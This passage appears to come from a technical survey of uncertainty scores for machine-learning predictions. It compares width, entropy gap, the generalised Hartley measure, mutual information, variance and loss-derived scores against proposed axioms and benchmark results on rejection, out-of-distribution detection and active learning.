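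Chau and colleagues also argue that the entropy gap violates monotonicity, the requirement that adding distributions to a set must not reduce its score. This seems mistaken, because adding distributions cannot lower the highest entropy or raise the lowest, so the gap cannot shrink. The lowest entropy, used alone as a measure of AU, does violate monotonicity.

The entropy gap may still be useful to someone who wants to know how random the outcome is. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) computes both the gap and Maximum Mean Imprecision, on the grounds that they summarise different aspects of a credal set. Its credal sets are built from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate outcomes with a guaranteed error rate.

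### The generalised Hartley measure

If the outcome is known only to belong to a set of n classes, the Hartley measure of uncertainty is log₂ n. Its generalisation to credal sets splits the total probability of 1 into pieces, each assigned to a group of classes. The piece for a single class is its lower probability, the lowest that any distribution in the credal set gives it. The piece for a pair is the pair's lower probability minus the pieces already assigned to its two classes, and so on for larger groups. The generalised measure is the sum of these pieces, each multiplied by log₂ of its group's size.

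In the three-member example, the lower probabilities of the classes are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two classes together have a lower probability of 0.6, so that pair gets 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other two pairs each have a lower probability of 0.3, so they get 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. This leaves 0.3 for the group of all three classes. The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.585, or 0.675 bits.

With two classes, only the piece for the pair contributes, and it equals b − a, so the measure equals the width. With more classes, the measure can distinguish sets that have the same width. A set that allows certainty in either of two classes scores 1 bit, and one that allows certainty in any of ten scores 3.32 bits.

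The drawback is the amount of computation. González-García and colleagues put it at 3^K steps per input for K classes, because the calculation for each group of classes involves all the smaller groups inside it. This is about 59,000 steps for ten classes and 3.5 billion for twenty.

### Highest-density regions as a score

A highest-density region can also provide a score without a credal set. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) measures EU as the volume of the highest-density region that holds a share 1 − α of Q's mass. The method, QUEST, is designed for predicting numbers, where Q is a density over parameters such as the mean and standard deviation of the outcome.

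For the coin, with α = 0.1, the QUEST score is 0.9 for the uniform belief, 0.36 for each of the two intervals and 0 for the two-point belief. A user who does not want to choose α can average the volume over all values of α from 0 to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 in the same order.

QUEST differs most from width when Q has separate peaks. If half of Q is uniform on [0, 0.1] and half is uniform on [0.9, 1], the region for α = 0.1 has a total length of 0.18, while its convex hull has a width of 1. Like differential entropy, QUEST measures how much of the range of θ remains plausible, regardless of how far apart the plausible values are. Its advantages over differential entropy are that it cannot be negative and that it excludes the least plausible values of θ, which may not matter in practice.

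When θ has several parameters, volume can again understate uncertainty. If the standard deviation of an outcome is known almost exactly, the region is nearly flat and its volume is close to zero, however uncertain the mean is. QUEST also can't be applied directly to an ensemble, because M separate spikes have no volume. One must first fit a density to them, and the score then depends on how smooth that density is.

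### Tests on trained models

González-García and colleagues compared three epistemic scores on 64 tabular datasets from the public KEEL repository. For each dataset, they trained ten random forests, which each average many decision trees, and took the convex hull of the ten outputs. They then rejected the inputs with the highest scores. The table gives the area (as a percentage) under the curve of accuracy on the remaining inputs against rejection rate, and the time taken to score a whole test set.

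| Score | Area, up to 10 classes (59 datasets) | Time | Area, over 10 classes (5 datasets) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the width | 86.8 | 0.004 s | 89.8 | 0.018 s |
| Entropy gap | 79.5 | 9.3 s | 84.5 | 11.7 s |
| Generalised Hartley | 87.1 | 8.7 s | – | – |

Width did almost as well as the Hartley measure and was about 2,000 times faster. The results were close partly because many of the datasets have only two classes, where the two scores are identical up to a constant factor. When the system used the entropy gap to reject progressively more inputs, accuracy fell in more than half of the steps. Hüllermeier and colleagues had already found that the gap performed clearly worse than width on nine two-class datasets.

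Rejection is an imperfect test of an epistemic score because a model also makes mistakes on inputs whose labels are random. In the same KEEL experiments, the lowest entropy in the set, which is meant to measure AU, reached an area of 89.2 on the datasets with up to ten classes, higher than all three epistemic scores.

Detecting unfamiliar images separates the credal scores more clearly. Wang and colleagues built box-shaped sets from their six models and report these average AUROCs:

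| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Hartley | Width | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip | Ships from other sources | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| SeaShip | Corrupted SeaShip images | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.830 | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.874 |

The Hartley measure came first every time and also beat the distance score computed from the same predictions, by up to 0.013. Width did slightly worse than the distance score in all four rows, probably because it depends only on the event on which the set is most divided. Chau and colleagues found that width and the Hartley measure performed almost identically, but they tested rejection, where the differences between scores tend to be small.

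### One bad member

Because width depends only on the two members furthest apart, one badly trained network can determine it. Suppose nine of ten networks output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the tenth outputs (0, 0, 1). The width is 0.9, but the distance score is only 0.09 because it averages over the members.

González-García and colleagues demonstrated the effect with image classifiers trained on FashionMNIST and SVHN. They took an ensemble of ten networks and added a model that assigns probability 1 to the same class for every image. The original networks gave this class almost no probability on images of other classes, so the width was close to 1 almost everywhere. It was slightly lower, around 0.99, on the few images where the original networks were less sure of the right answer and so gave the constant class a little probability. Width therefore ranked some of the hardest images as the least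 uncertain, and accuracy fell as the system rejected more images. The entropy gap and the Hartley measure were less affected.

González-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the credal set rather than the score, which is fair in that no score can fix a bad set. But scores differ in how much a single member of the set can distort them, and width is close to the worst in this respect.

Width also depends on the number of members, even if all of them are good. Adding a member can never reduce the width. If each member's θ is drawn independently and uniformly from an interval of length 0.4, the expected width is 0.27 with five members, 0.33 with ten and 0.39 with a hundred. A threshold set for one ensemble size therefore does not suit another.

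A common defence is to include only models that fit the data well, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty: A Credal Approach* proposes. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels, and its relative likelihood is that product divided by the best model's. An engineer sets a minimum relative likelihood, such as 0.1, and discards models below it. The constant predictor would fail any such test. In the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, a credal method based on relative likelihood was one of the methods that clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images.

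If applied literally, the relative likelihood cut is extremely strict for large datasets. With 60,000 training images, a cut of 0.1 allows an average extra loss of only 0.00004 nats per image, so most independently trained networks would probably fail. An engineer who lowers the cut to keep them is again choosing the width of the credal set.

A member that fits well overall can still make a wild prediction on a particular input. González-García and colleagues mention another approach, which keeps only the predictions closest to one another. This removes a stray prediction, but it would also remove the only member that correctly gave a dangerous outcome a high probability.

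## The axioms proposed for epistemic scores and which scores satisfy them

The scores described so far rank some beliefs in opposite orders, yet their results in tests on trained models often differ by only a few hundredths. Wimmer and colleagues instead listed properties, called axioms, that any uncertainty measure should have, and checked mutual information (MI) against them. One axiom requires equal scores for two beliefs about a coin that differ only in where they are centred, and MI fails it. Much of the later work on classification reuses or amends this list, along with a false claim about MI.

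### The original list

Let θ follow Q. A mean-preserving spread replaces θ with θ + Z, where the noise Z averages zero for every value of θ, so that E[Z | θ] = 0, and is not always zero. A location shift replaces θ with θ + z, where z is a constant other than zero. In both cases, the result Q′ must still consist of valid probabilities. With δ for a belief that puts all its weight on a single θ, the axioms for an epistemic score are:

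| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | The score is never below zero | EU(Q) ≥ 0 |
| Certainty | The score is zero if only one θ is possible | EU(δ) = 0 |
| Uniform | The score is highest for the uniform belief | EU(Q) ≤ EU(uniform) |
| Spread, weak | A mean-preserving spread never lowers the score | EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) |
| Spread, strict | A mean-preserving spread always raises the score | EU(Q′) > EU(Q) |
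| Shift | A location shift leaves the score unchanged | EU(Q′) = EU(Q) |

Wimmer and colleagues also apply the uniform and spread axioms to total uncertainty (TU). The entropy of the mean prediction fails the strict spread axiom, because a mean-preserving spread does not change the mean. They count this against entropy, but the total variance and the distance-based TU fail for the same reason. Any measure of how unpredictable the next outcome is will also fail, since the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the mean. Sale and colleagues state that their variance measures satisfy the strict axiom for both TU and EU, but their proof covers only EU.

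Another axiom requires that aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and TU not fall when Q shifts, without changing shape, towards the point where all classes are equally likely. The average entropy can violate this when Q is lopsided. Suppose Q gives weight 0.8 to a coin bias of 0.33 and 0.2 to a bias of 0.93. Adding 0.05 to both moves the mean from 0.45 to 0.5 but lowers the average entropy from 0.805 to 0.795 bits. The aleatoric variance of a coin is μ(1 − μ) − Var(θ), which always rises when such a shift moves the mean closer to one half, because Var(θ) stays the same.

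### The revised list

In their paper on distance-based scores, Sale and colleagues keep the uniform axiom for TU. For EU, they instead require the even split to score highest among beliefs without AU. The even split gives weight 1/K to certainty in each of the K classes, so for a coin it is the two-point belief. They reason that a belief without AU contains only epistemic uncertainty, which is greatest when the belief favours no outcome.

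The axioms also require that neither AU nor EU exceed TU. Two more, taken from properties of Shannon entropy, require the TU of a whole to be at most the sum of the TUs of its parts, and to equal that sum when the parts are independent. Sale and colleagues state that their distance scores satisfy all the axioms, but the equality fails for two fair coins. Each coin has a TU of 0.5, so the sum is 1, but the pair has four equally likely outcomes and a TU of 0.75.

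Their later paper on class-wise scores, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, returns to the uniform axiom for EU, although it calls the axiom controversial. It also strengthens the certainty axiom to require that EU be zero when θ is known and positive otherwise.

### Two axioms that mutual information fails

MI is 0.279 bits for the uniform belief about a coin and 1 bit for the two-point belief, so it fails the uniform axiom. The gap widens as classes are added. With K classes, the uniform belief has an MI of ln K + 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) nats, which never exceeds 0.423 nats (0.61 bits), while the even split has an MI of ln K nats, which has no upper limit. For ten classes, MI is 0.54 bits for the uniform belief and 3.32 bits for the even split.

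MI also fails the shift axiom. For a belief that is uniform on the interval [a, b], the average entropy in nats is

[G(b) − G(a) + G(1 − a) − G(1 − b)] / (b − a), with G(x) = x²/4 − ½x² ln x.

Here G is the antiderivative of −x ln x. Subtracting the result from the entropy of the midpoint gives MI. The table covers the centred interval, the shifted interval and the interval that ends at 1, all of width 0.4.

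| Interval | Entropy of the mean (nats) | Average entropy (nats) | MI (nats) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.6931 | 0.6660 | 0.0271 | 0.039 |
| [0.45, 0.85] | 0.6474 | 0.6174 | 0.0301 | 0.043 |
| [0.6, 1] | 0.5004 | 0.4534 | 0.0470 | 0.068 |

The first two values are nearly equal, so this pair illustrates the violation much less strongly than the 0.08 bits that Wimmer and colleagues give for the shifted interval would suggest. The violation is still real, and it becomes large when the mean is near 0 or 1. For a narrow belief about a coin, MI is approximately Var(θ)/(2μ(1 − μ)), so moving the mean from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies MI by about five.

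### Mutual information satisfies the spread axiom

Wimmer and colleagues also state that MI violates the spread axiom. This is wrong, and a short proof shows why. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Jensen's inequality applies this to the noise added to a given θ:

E[H(θ + Z) | θ] ≤ H(θ + E[Z | θ]) = H(θ)

Averaging both sides over Q shows that a mean-preserving spread cannot raise the average entropy. The spread also leaves the mean unchanged, so the entropy of the mean stays the same. MI is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy, so it cannot fall. Because entropy is strictly concave, the inequality is strict whenever the noise has any effect, so MI satisfies both the weak and strict versions of the axiom.

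The supposed counterexample starts with a belief split evenly between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 and moves to the uniform belief. The mean changes from 0.70 to 0.50, so this is not a mean-preserving spread. MI rises from 0.242 to 0.279 bits, as Wimmer and colleagues say an epistemic score should when belief spreads over more hypotheses.

Sale and colleagues corrected the error in December 2023, in an appendix to their preprint on variance. Their proof uses an equivalent argument, applying Jensen's inequality to the KL divergence from the mean. Four of the five people who wrote the original critique, including Wimmer, also wrote the correction.

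*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) still lists the spread axiom among those MI violates and gives this as a reason to use variance instead. Toure and Stephens also claim that MI violates it, and present strict growth under spread as an advantage of their summed class-wise score, Σ Cₖ, over exact MI, but both scores satisfy the strict axiom.

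### The uniform axiom contradicts the strict spread axiom

No score can satisfy both the uniform axiom and the strict spread axiom. Suppose we draw a bias θ from the uniform belief, toss a coin with that bias, and replace θ with 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Given θ, the new value is 1 with probability θ, so its mean is θ and the replacement adds zero-mean noise. Averaged over θ, heads and tails are equally likely, so the new values follow the two-point belief, which is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the uniform belief. The strict spread axiom requires the two-point belief to score higher than the uniform belief, but the uniform axiom doesn't allow any belief to do so.

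With the weak spread axiom, the two beliefs must receive the same score. Wimmer and colleagues, however, argue that someone with the two-point belief knows more than someone with a uniform belief. A score that reflected this by ranking the two-point belief lower would violate even the weak version of their own axiom.

The construction works for any Q and any number of classes. One draws θ from Q, draws a class from θ, and moves the weight to certainty in that class. This puts all the weight on certain outcomes without changing the mean prediction. Sale and colleagues use this fact to find the maximum of their distance score. It also supports their revision of the axioms. Under the weak spread axiom, some belief without AU always scores at least as high as Q, and their replacement for the uniform axiom gives the even split the highest score among those beliefs, so together the two axioms give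 the even split the highest score of all.

Sale and colleagues say in their variance preprint that the uniform axiom is hard to satisfy in general. Variance cannot satisfy it, because spreading out a distribution strictly increases its variance.

### A different meaning of spread

Differential entropy, the entropy of Q as a density over θ, satisfies the two axioms that MI fails but fails all the others. Goring and colleagues point out that it is negative for most beliefs. It is minus infinity when θ is known, and it falls from zero to minus infinity when the coin-tossing procedure turns the uniform belief into the two-point belief.

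Differential entropy fails the spread axiom because the axiom allows noise that depends on θ. Adding independent noise to a variable never lowers its differential entropy, but noise that pushes high biases towards 1 and low biases towards 0 can lower it by concentrating the probability near a few values.

Goring and colleagues object to ordering beliefs by variance, partly because it is undefined for some distributions. They define spread by levelling instead, which moves weight from regions where the density of Q is high to regions where it is low, without creating a new peak. Two densities are equally spread if, for every height t, the regions where they exceed t have the same size. The uniform belief is then the most spread, and a belief with two sharp, distant peaks becomes more spread as weight moves from the peaks to the middle. Variance usually falls when this happens, which Goring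 and colleagues take as evidence against variance.

The score proposed by Goring and colleagues, the volume of the smallest region that holds a given share of Q's weight, satisfies their version of the axioms. This is almost guaranteed, because that volume depends only on the sizes of the regions used to define levelling. They raise the same objection to earlier axioms for regression, which order beliefs by variance and so guarantee that variance satisfies them. They defend their own definition of spread on the grounds that two densities are equally spread exactly when they deviate equally from a uniform distribution, between any two heights and under a whole family of divergences. This makes the definition natural, but it still treats the uniform belief as the most uncertain, which is the point in dispute.

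Levelling also leaves many pairs of beliefs unordered, such as the Dirichlets with parameters (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2), because the first has both the higher maximum density and the higher minimum. Its density grows without limit towards the edges and has a minimum of about 0.64, while the second's density peaks at 1.5 in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Averaged over all shares, the volume is slightly smaller for the first (0.363) than for the second (0.375), but the variance is larger for the first (0.125) than for the second (0.05).

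If spreading means adding zero-mean noise, the most spread belief is an even split among the distributions that make one outcome certain, whereas if it means levelling, the most spread belief is uniform. Wimmer and colleagues' list of axioms defines spread by added noise but puts the maximum at the uniform belief, so its strict version is inconsistent.

### Useless scores can pass

The weak axioms are consistent, but they exclude very little. For example, the width of Q's support satisfies them. For a coin, this width is the largest bias that Q allows minus the smallest. It is never negative, is zero only when θ is known, and does not change under a shift. It reaches its maximum of 1 for the uniform belief, though other beliefs also reach it. A mean-preserving spread cannot reduce it, because each original θ is the average of the values the noise moves it to, so the new range must extend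 at least as far in both directions.

This score is nevertheless useless for an evidential network, because the support of every Dirichlet has width 1. A cruder score, which is 0 when θ is known and 1 otherwise, also satisfies all the weak axioms. It would give the same value to almost every prediction of any model.

Requiring strict growth under spread eliminates both of these scores, but still leaves a wide choice. For a coin, one can take any power p greater than 1 and define

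EU(Q) = minimum over q of E[ |θ − q|ᵖ ]

Each of these scores is zero only when θ is known, is unchanged by shifts, strictly increases when the belief is spread out, and is highest for the two-point belief. With p = 2, the score is the variance. Suppose one belief is split evenly between biases of 0.3 and 0.7, and another puts weight 0.8 on 0.5 and 0.1 on each of 0.1 and 0.9. The variances are 0.040 and 0.032, so the first belief is rated more uncertain. With p = 4, the scores are 0.0016 and 0.0051, so the second belief's score is about three times as high.

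An engineer who accepts every axiom on the revised list must therefore still decide how much a small chance of a large error should count. Alamri and colleagues reject axioms as a starting point and derive the score from a loss function, which settles this question directly.

### The argument against additivity

Wimmer and colleagues have a separate argument that TU should not be the sum of AU and EU. It concerns a learner that has not yet seen any data, and has five premises:

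1. EU is at its maximum, because the learner knows nothing about θ.
2. TU is at its maximum too.
3. The two maximums are equal.
4. TU = AU + EU.
5. AU is positive, because the outcome really is random.

The first three premises make EU equal to TU. If TU is also the sum of AU and EU, then AU must be zero, which contradicts the fifth premise. The premises therefore cannot all be true.

MI avoids the contradiction because the uniform belief does not maximize it. Wimmer and colleagues regard this as the flaw in MI. Someone who accepts the revised axioms need not agree, since those axioms do not require the uniform belief to maximize EU.

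The premises also mix two meanings of AU. The fifth is about the true AU, a fixed property of the coin, whereas the entropy decomposition uses an average over the learner's belief. MI and AU are guaranteed to add up to TU only when AU is that average. Under a uniform belief, TU is 1 bit and MI is 0.279 bits. If the coin is fair, the true AU is 1 bit and the sum is 1.279 bits, which is more than TU. If the coin has two heads, the true AU is zero and the sum is only 0.279 bits. The argument is therefore a good reason not to read the average entropy as the randomness of the world, but it does not refute the decomposition as an account of the learner's belief.

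Wimmer and colleagues suggest that TU minus EU might at best be a lower bound on the true AU. This would hold for an ideal measure that met their premises, but not for MI. After ten heads in a row, a learner who started with a uniform belief has a TU of 0.414 bits and an MI of 0.051 bits. If the coin has two heads, the difference of 0.363 bits is higher than the true AU, which is zero.

The credal measures for two classes show how AU can work as a lower bound. For a learner that considers every bias possible, TU and EU are both 1, and AU, which is computed from the most favourable bias in the set, is 0. If the coin is fair and the set shrinks to the single bias 0.5, AU rises to its true value of 0.5. TU equals AU plus EU throughout, and the contradiction disappears because AU is only a lower bound on the true randomness until the learner knows θ.

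### Whether a shift should leave the score unchanged

Sale and colleagues defend the shift axiom by arguing that EU should measure only how much an agent knows. If two beliefs have the same shape, the agent knows the same amount about θ in both cases, so any difference in score must come from the randomness of the outcome.

Toure and Stephens reply that a score should violate the axiom when rare classes matter. Variance satisfies it but tends to give low scores to unlikely classes, a problem called boundary suppression. Their class-wise score Cₖ counteracts this by dividing the variance by twice the mean, which violates the axiom. For a belief split evenly between biases of 0.2 and 0.4, the sum of the Cₖ is 0.0238 nats. Adding 0.15 to both biases leaves the variance unchanged but lowers the sum to 0.0202 nats.

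A score can have both properties or neither, although they describe this as a trade-off. In the earlier disease example, one sample in a hundred gives probability 1 and the others give 0. The variance is only 0.0099. The width of the support has both properties, since it satisfies the shift axiom and reaches its maximum of 1 here. MI has neither, since it violates the axiom and is still suppressed, at 0.081 bits compared with 1 bit for an even split. The properties can occur separately because a shift compares beliefs of the same shape, while suppression affects beliefs whose shape has to change near the boundary.

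The axiom also assumes that equal steps in probability represent equal amounts of knowledge. Whether they do depends on what one means by knowledge. Estimating a bias with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 tosses when the bias is near 0.5, but only about 200 when it is near 0.02. So if ignorance means the amount of data needed to estimate θ precisely, a belief of a given width represents less ignorance near the boundary than in the middle, but it represents more if ignorance means how much the next toss would reveal, which is what MI measures.

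Both views may be wrong for someone who has to act, because the decision depends on where the belief lies relative to a threshold. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds 2 per cent. A belief that ranges from 0 to 4 per cent leaves the decision open, while one that ranges from 48 to 52 per cent does not. With a treatment threshold of 50 per cent, only the second belief leaves it open. A shift-invariant score gives the two beliefs the same value whatever the threshold, and MI always ranks the one near zero higher. Rare classes are therefore a reason to drop the shift axiom only if the thresholds for action are also low.

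An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet, which covers the whole range of probabilities, so any shift would push some of its weight below 0 or above 1. The axiom therefore never applies to two Dirichlets, and no score can violate it on an evidential network's outputs. It matters mainly for ensembles and for beliefs limited to part of the range.

### Scores compared

The table shows which axioms the main scores satisfy. "Tied" means that a score reaches its maximum for the belief in question but also for others. For example, the sum of the Cₖ is (K − 1)/2 for every belief that divides its weight among all K certain outcomes, so a 99-to-1 split scores as high as an even one. Width and the entropy gap use the full support of Q. The expected pairwise KL divergence satisfies the spread axiom because KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so Jensen's inequality applies again. Sale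 and colleagues had left this question open.

| Score | Never negative | Zero only if θ is known | Highest for the uniform belief | Highest for the even split | Grows under spread | Unchanged by a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Strictly | No |
| Pairwise KL | Yes | Yes | No | Tied (infinite) | Strictly, while finite | No |
| Summed variance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Strictly | Yes |
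| Sum of the Cₖ | Yes | Yes | No | Tied | Strictly | No |
| Distance score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Width of the support | Yes | Yes | Tied | Tied | Weakly | Yes |
| Entropy gap of the support | Yes | Yes | Tied | Tied | Weakly | No |
| Differential entropy of Q | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Highest-density volume | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

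## Deriving the score from the loss of the task

Several scores satisfy the revised axioms but rank beliefs differently, so the axioms don't determine which score to use. The main alternative is to specify what the system will do with its prediction and how much loss each mistake causes, then define EU as the expected reduction in loss from knowing the true θ. For example, if a user only has to bet on heads or tails, uncertainty about the coin's bias matters only if learning the bias might change the bet.

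### The value of knowing θ

Suppose a user must choose an action a, such as a forecast or a bet. Let L(a, θ) be the expected loss of that action when outcomes follow θ. A user who knows only Q must choose one action for every θ that Q allows, while a user who learns θ first can choose the best action for it. This gives

TU = min over a of E[L(a, θ)]

AU = E[min over a of L(a, θ)]

EU = TU − AU

EU is never negative, because a user who learns θ can always ignore it. Decision analysts call EU the expected value of perfect information about θ. Someone who believes Q cannot expect any amount of data about θ to reduce their loss by more than EU.

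Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the user's forecast gave to the actual outcome. Without knowing θ, the user's best forecast is the mean prediction μ, which has an expected loss of H(μ). If the user knows θ, the expected loss is H(θ), which is lower on average by MI. With squared error summed over the classes (the Brier loss), the best forecast without knowing θ is again μ. Knowing θ reduces the expected loss from 1 − Σ μₖ² to 1 − E[Σ θₖ²], and the difference is the summed variance.

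With 0–1 loss, the user names one class and pays 1 if it is wrong. The best choice without θ is the class with the highest mean probability, and the best choice with θ is the class with the highest θₖ. The saving is

EU = E[max θₖ] − max E[θₖ]

TU and AU are the same as in the distance-based approach, but EU is now the difference between them. The table compares the three losses on the four beliefs about a coin and on the interval from 0.6 to 1.

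| Belief | Log loss (bits) | Squared error | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Two-point | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Centred interval | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
| Shifted interval | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Uniform on [0.6, 1] | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.000 |

For the shifted interval, a bet on heads is wrong only if θ lies between 0.45 and 0.5, which has probability 1/8. Switching to tails would then raise the chance of winning by 0.05 on average, so the score is 1/8 × 0.05, or about 0.006.

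The three intervals have the same width, but towards the boundary the score rises with log loss, stays constant with squared error and falls to zero with 0–1 loss. With 0–1 loss, the score is zero whenever all plausible models give the highest probability to the same class, because the user would then predict that class whatever the value of θ. Hofman and colleagues warn that much can remain unknown in that case.

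The 0–1 score can also be low when models disagree about the top class. The score is 0.067 for the nearly uniform outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), because learning which output is correct would raise the chance of naming the right class only from 0.333 to 0.4.

### A score for every proper scoring rule

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) independently extended this construction to all proper scoring rules. These are the losses for which an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss.

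Let G(θ) be minus the lowest expected loss that a user who knows θ can achieve. G is always convex. The extra loss from forecasting q when θ is true is

D(θ‖q) = G(θ) − G(q) − ∇G(q) · (θ − q)

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of G at θ above the tangent to G at q. If the forecast is the mean prediction, averaging over Q removes the last term and leaves

EU = E[G(θ)] − G(μ)

G is minus the entropy for log loss, Σ θₖ² − 1 for squared error, and max θₖ − 1 for 0–1 loss. Because G is convex, a mean-preserving spread never lowers any score in the family. If G is strictly convex, as it is for log loss and squared error, the spread always raises the score. For 0–1 loss, G is linear wherever the same class is most probable, so a spread within one such region does not change the score.

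Kotelevskii and Panov obtain further scores by changing what they substitute for the true distribution and for the forecast. Each can be either a random draw from Q or the mean prediction. With log loss, using two draws gives pairwise KL. Using a draw for the truth and the mean for the forecast gives MI, and swapping them gives reverse MI. Alamri and colleagues object that listing the combinations does not establish which one to use.

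Hofman and colleagues (2024) recommend two random draws, arguing that a randomly drawn forecast represents the belief more faithfully than the mean does. But a user who wants a low loss would not forecast at random. With squared error, a random forecast has twice the expected excess loss of the mean.

The same paper extends the family to credal sets by taking the largest divergence between any two members. If the set contains every θ above one half, its width is one half, but its 0–1 score is zero because the same prediction is optimal under every member.

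### Selective prediction

If the right score depends on the loss, a score derived from a task's own loss should do best on that task. In a 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues tested this on selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning.

In selective prediction, a system abstains on the inputs with the highest scores and incurs the loss on the rest. Hofman and colleagues prove that the average loss over all abstention rates is lowest when the system ranks inputs by their expected loss. If Q is accurate, this expected loss is the total uncertainty derived from the task's loss. EU leaves out the part of this loss that comes from randomness.

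They trained random forests of 20 trees on two tabular datasets. The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest at a location, and in Poker Hand it is to predict the value of a hand of cards. The table gives the loss on the inputs that the system kept, averaged over all abstention rates and three runs. For each column, they ranked the inputs by the total uncertainty derived from a different loss.

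| Dataset | Loss of the task | Ranked by log loss | Ranked by squared error | Ranked by 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Covertype | Squared error | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Covertype | 0–1 | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker Hand | Log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker Hand | Squared error | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker Hand | 0–1 | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

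The matching score has the lowest loss in three of the six rows and is within 0.002 of the lowest in the others. In these tests, matching clearly helped only when the alternative suited the task poorly, such as ranking by log loss for a 0–1 task. Epistemic scores did worse than the corresponding total scores, as the theory predicts. For the 0–1 task on Covertype, the epistemic scores gave losses of 0.276 when derived from log loss, 0.266 from squared error and 0.233 from 0–1 loss.

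The approach also works for language models, where the loss may compare whole answers. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) measures total uncertainty as the expected task loss of the best available answer. On question answering, translation and summarisation, this measure predicted answer quality better than other measures in most cases and was competitive in the rest.

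### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For out-of-distribution detection, Hofman and colleagues compared the three epistemic scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of food. MI had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of training data, unfamiliar data and source of Q. With ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, its lead over variance was small:

| Unfamiliar data | MI | Variance | 0–1 score |
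|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The gap was sometimes much larger. When an ImageNet model with dropout had to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar, MI reached 0.969, the 0–1 score 0.857 and variance 0.580. The 0–1 score is at a disadvantage because it is zero whenever the samples agree on the top class, however much their confidence varies.

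Detecting unfamiliar inputs involves no loss on class predictions, so MI's success at this task is not an example of matching the score to the loss. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible detector uses the ratio of an input's density among unfamiliar data to its density among familiar data. Neither density depends on the class probabilities. MI's good results therefore depend on these benchmarks, and the distance score usually did even better in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

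A more basic problem with unfamiliar inputs is that there may be no true θ, and then the loss that knowing it would save has no meaning. Kotelevskii and Panov illustrate this with a picture of a pigeon shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. No distribution over "cat" and "dog" is correct for that picture.

Their experiments fit this diagnosis. They trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several scores of each kind. On blurred versions of the same images, which still belong to the original classes, epistemic scores reached an AUROC of 0.776 and aleatoric scores 0.714. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of them, epistemic scores fell to 0.740 and aleatoric scores rose to 0.849. They also found that scores performed more reliably when derived from the loss used to train the networks.

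### Choosing which inputs to label

Hofman and colleagues ran the active learning experiments on six image datasets, four of them medical. They trained small networks with dropout on between 100 and 1,000 labelled images, then added the same number of newly labelled images in each of 50 rounds. On the three main datasets, choosing images by the 0–1 score gave the lowest error for a given number of labels, and the score also performed well on the other three. They reason that a label is most useful when plausible models disagree about the top class, whereas MI and variance also increase when models disagree in ways that would not change the prediction.

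This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 0–1 score estimates how much the system would gain at one input from knowing θ there. But a new label does not reveal θ, and retraining on it also changes the model's predictions on other inputs. An image with a high score could still be a poor choice to label if few other images resemble it.

Paplhám and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true θ. They could then compute the regret that EU is meant to estimate, which is the actual excess loss of the model's forecast over the best forecast. They then requested labels for the images with the highest regret. On a suite of image datasets from several fields, this was typically no better than choosing at random, and on a dataset of faces it improved age predictions by 3 to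 8 per cent. Ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better on both. So even a perfect estimate of the regret can be a poor way to choose which images to label.

### Comparing scores with the actual regret

A loss-based score estimates the regret, so Paplhám and colleagues also used the regret to evaluate 14 methods of uncertainty estimation. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images. They computed each method's epistemic scores with log loss, ranked the methods by how well these scores identified images with high regret, and compared this ranking with those from the usual tests.

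| Other test | Rank correlation with the regret test |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Active learning | 0.18 |
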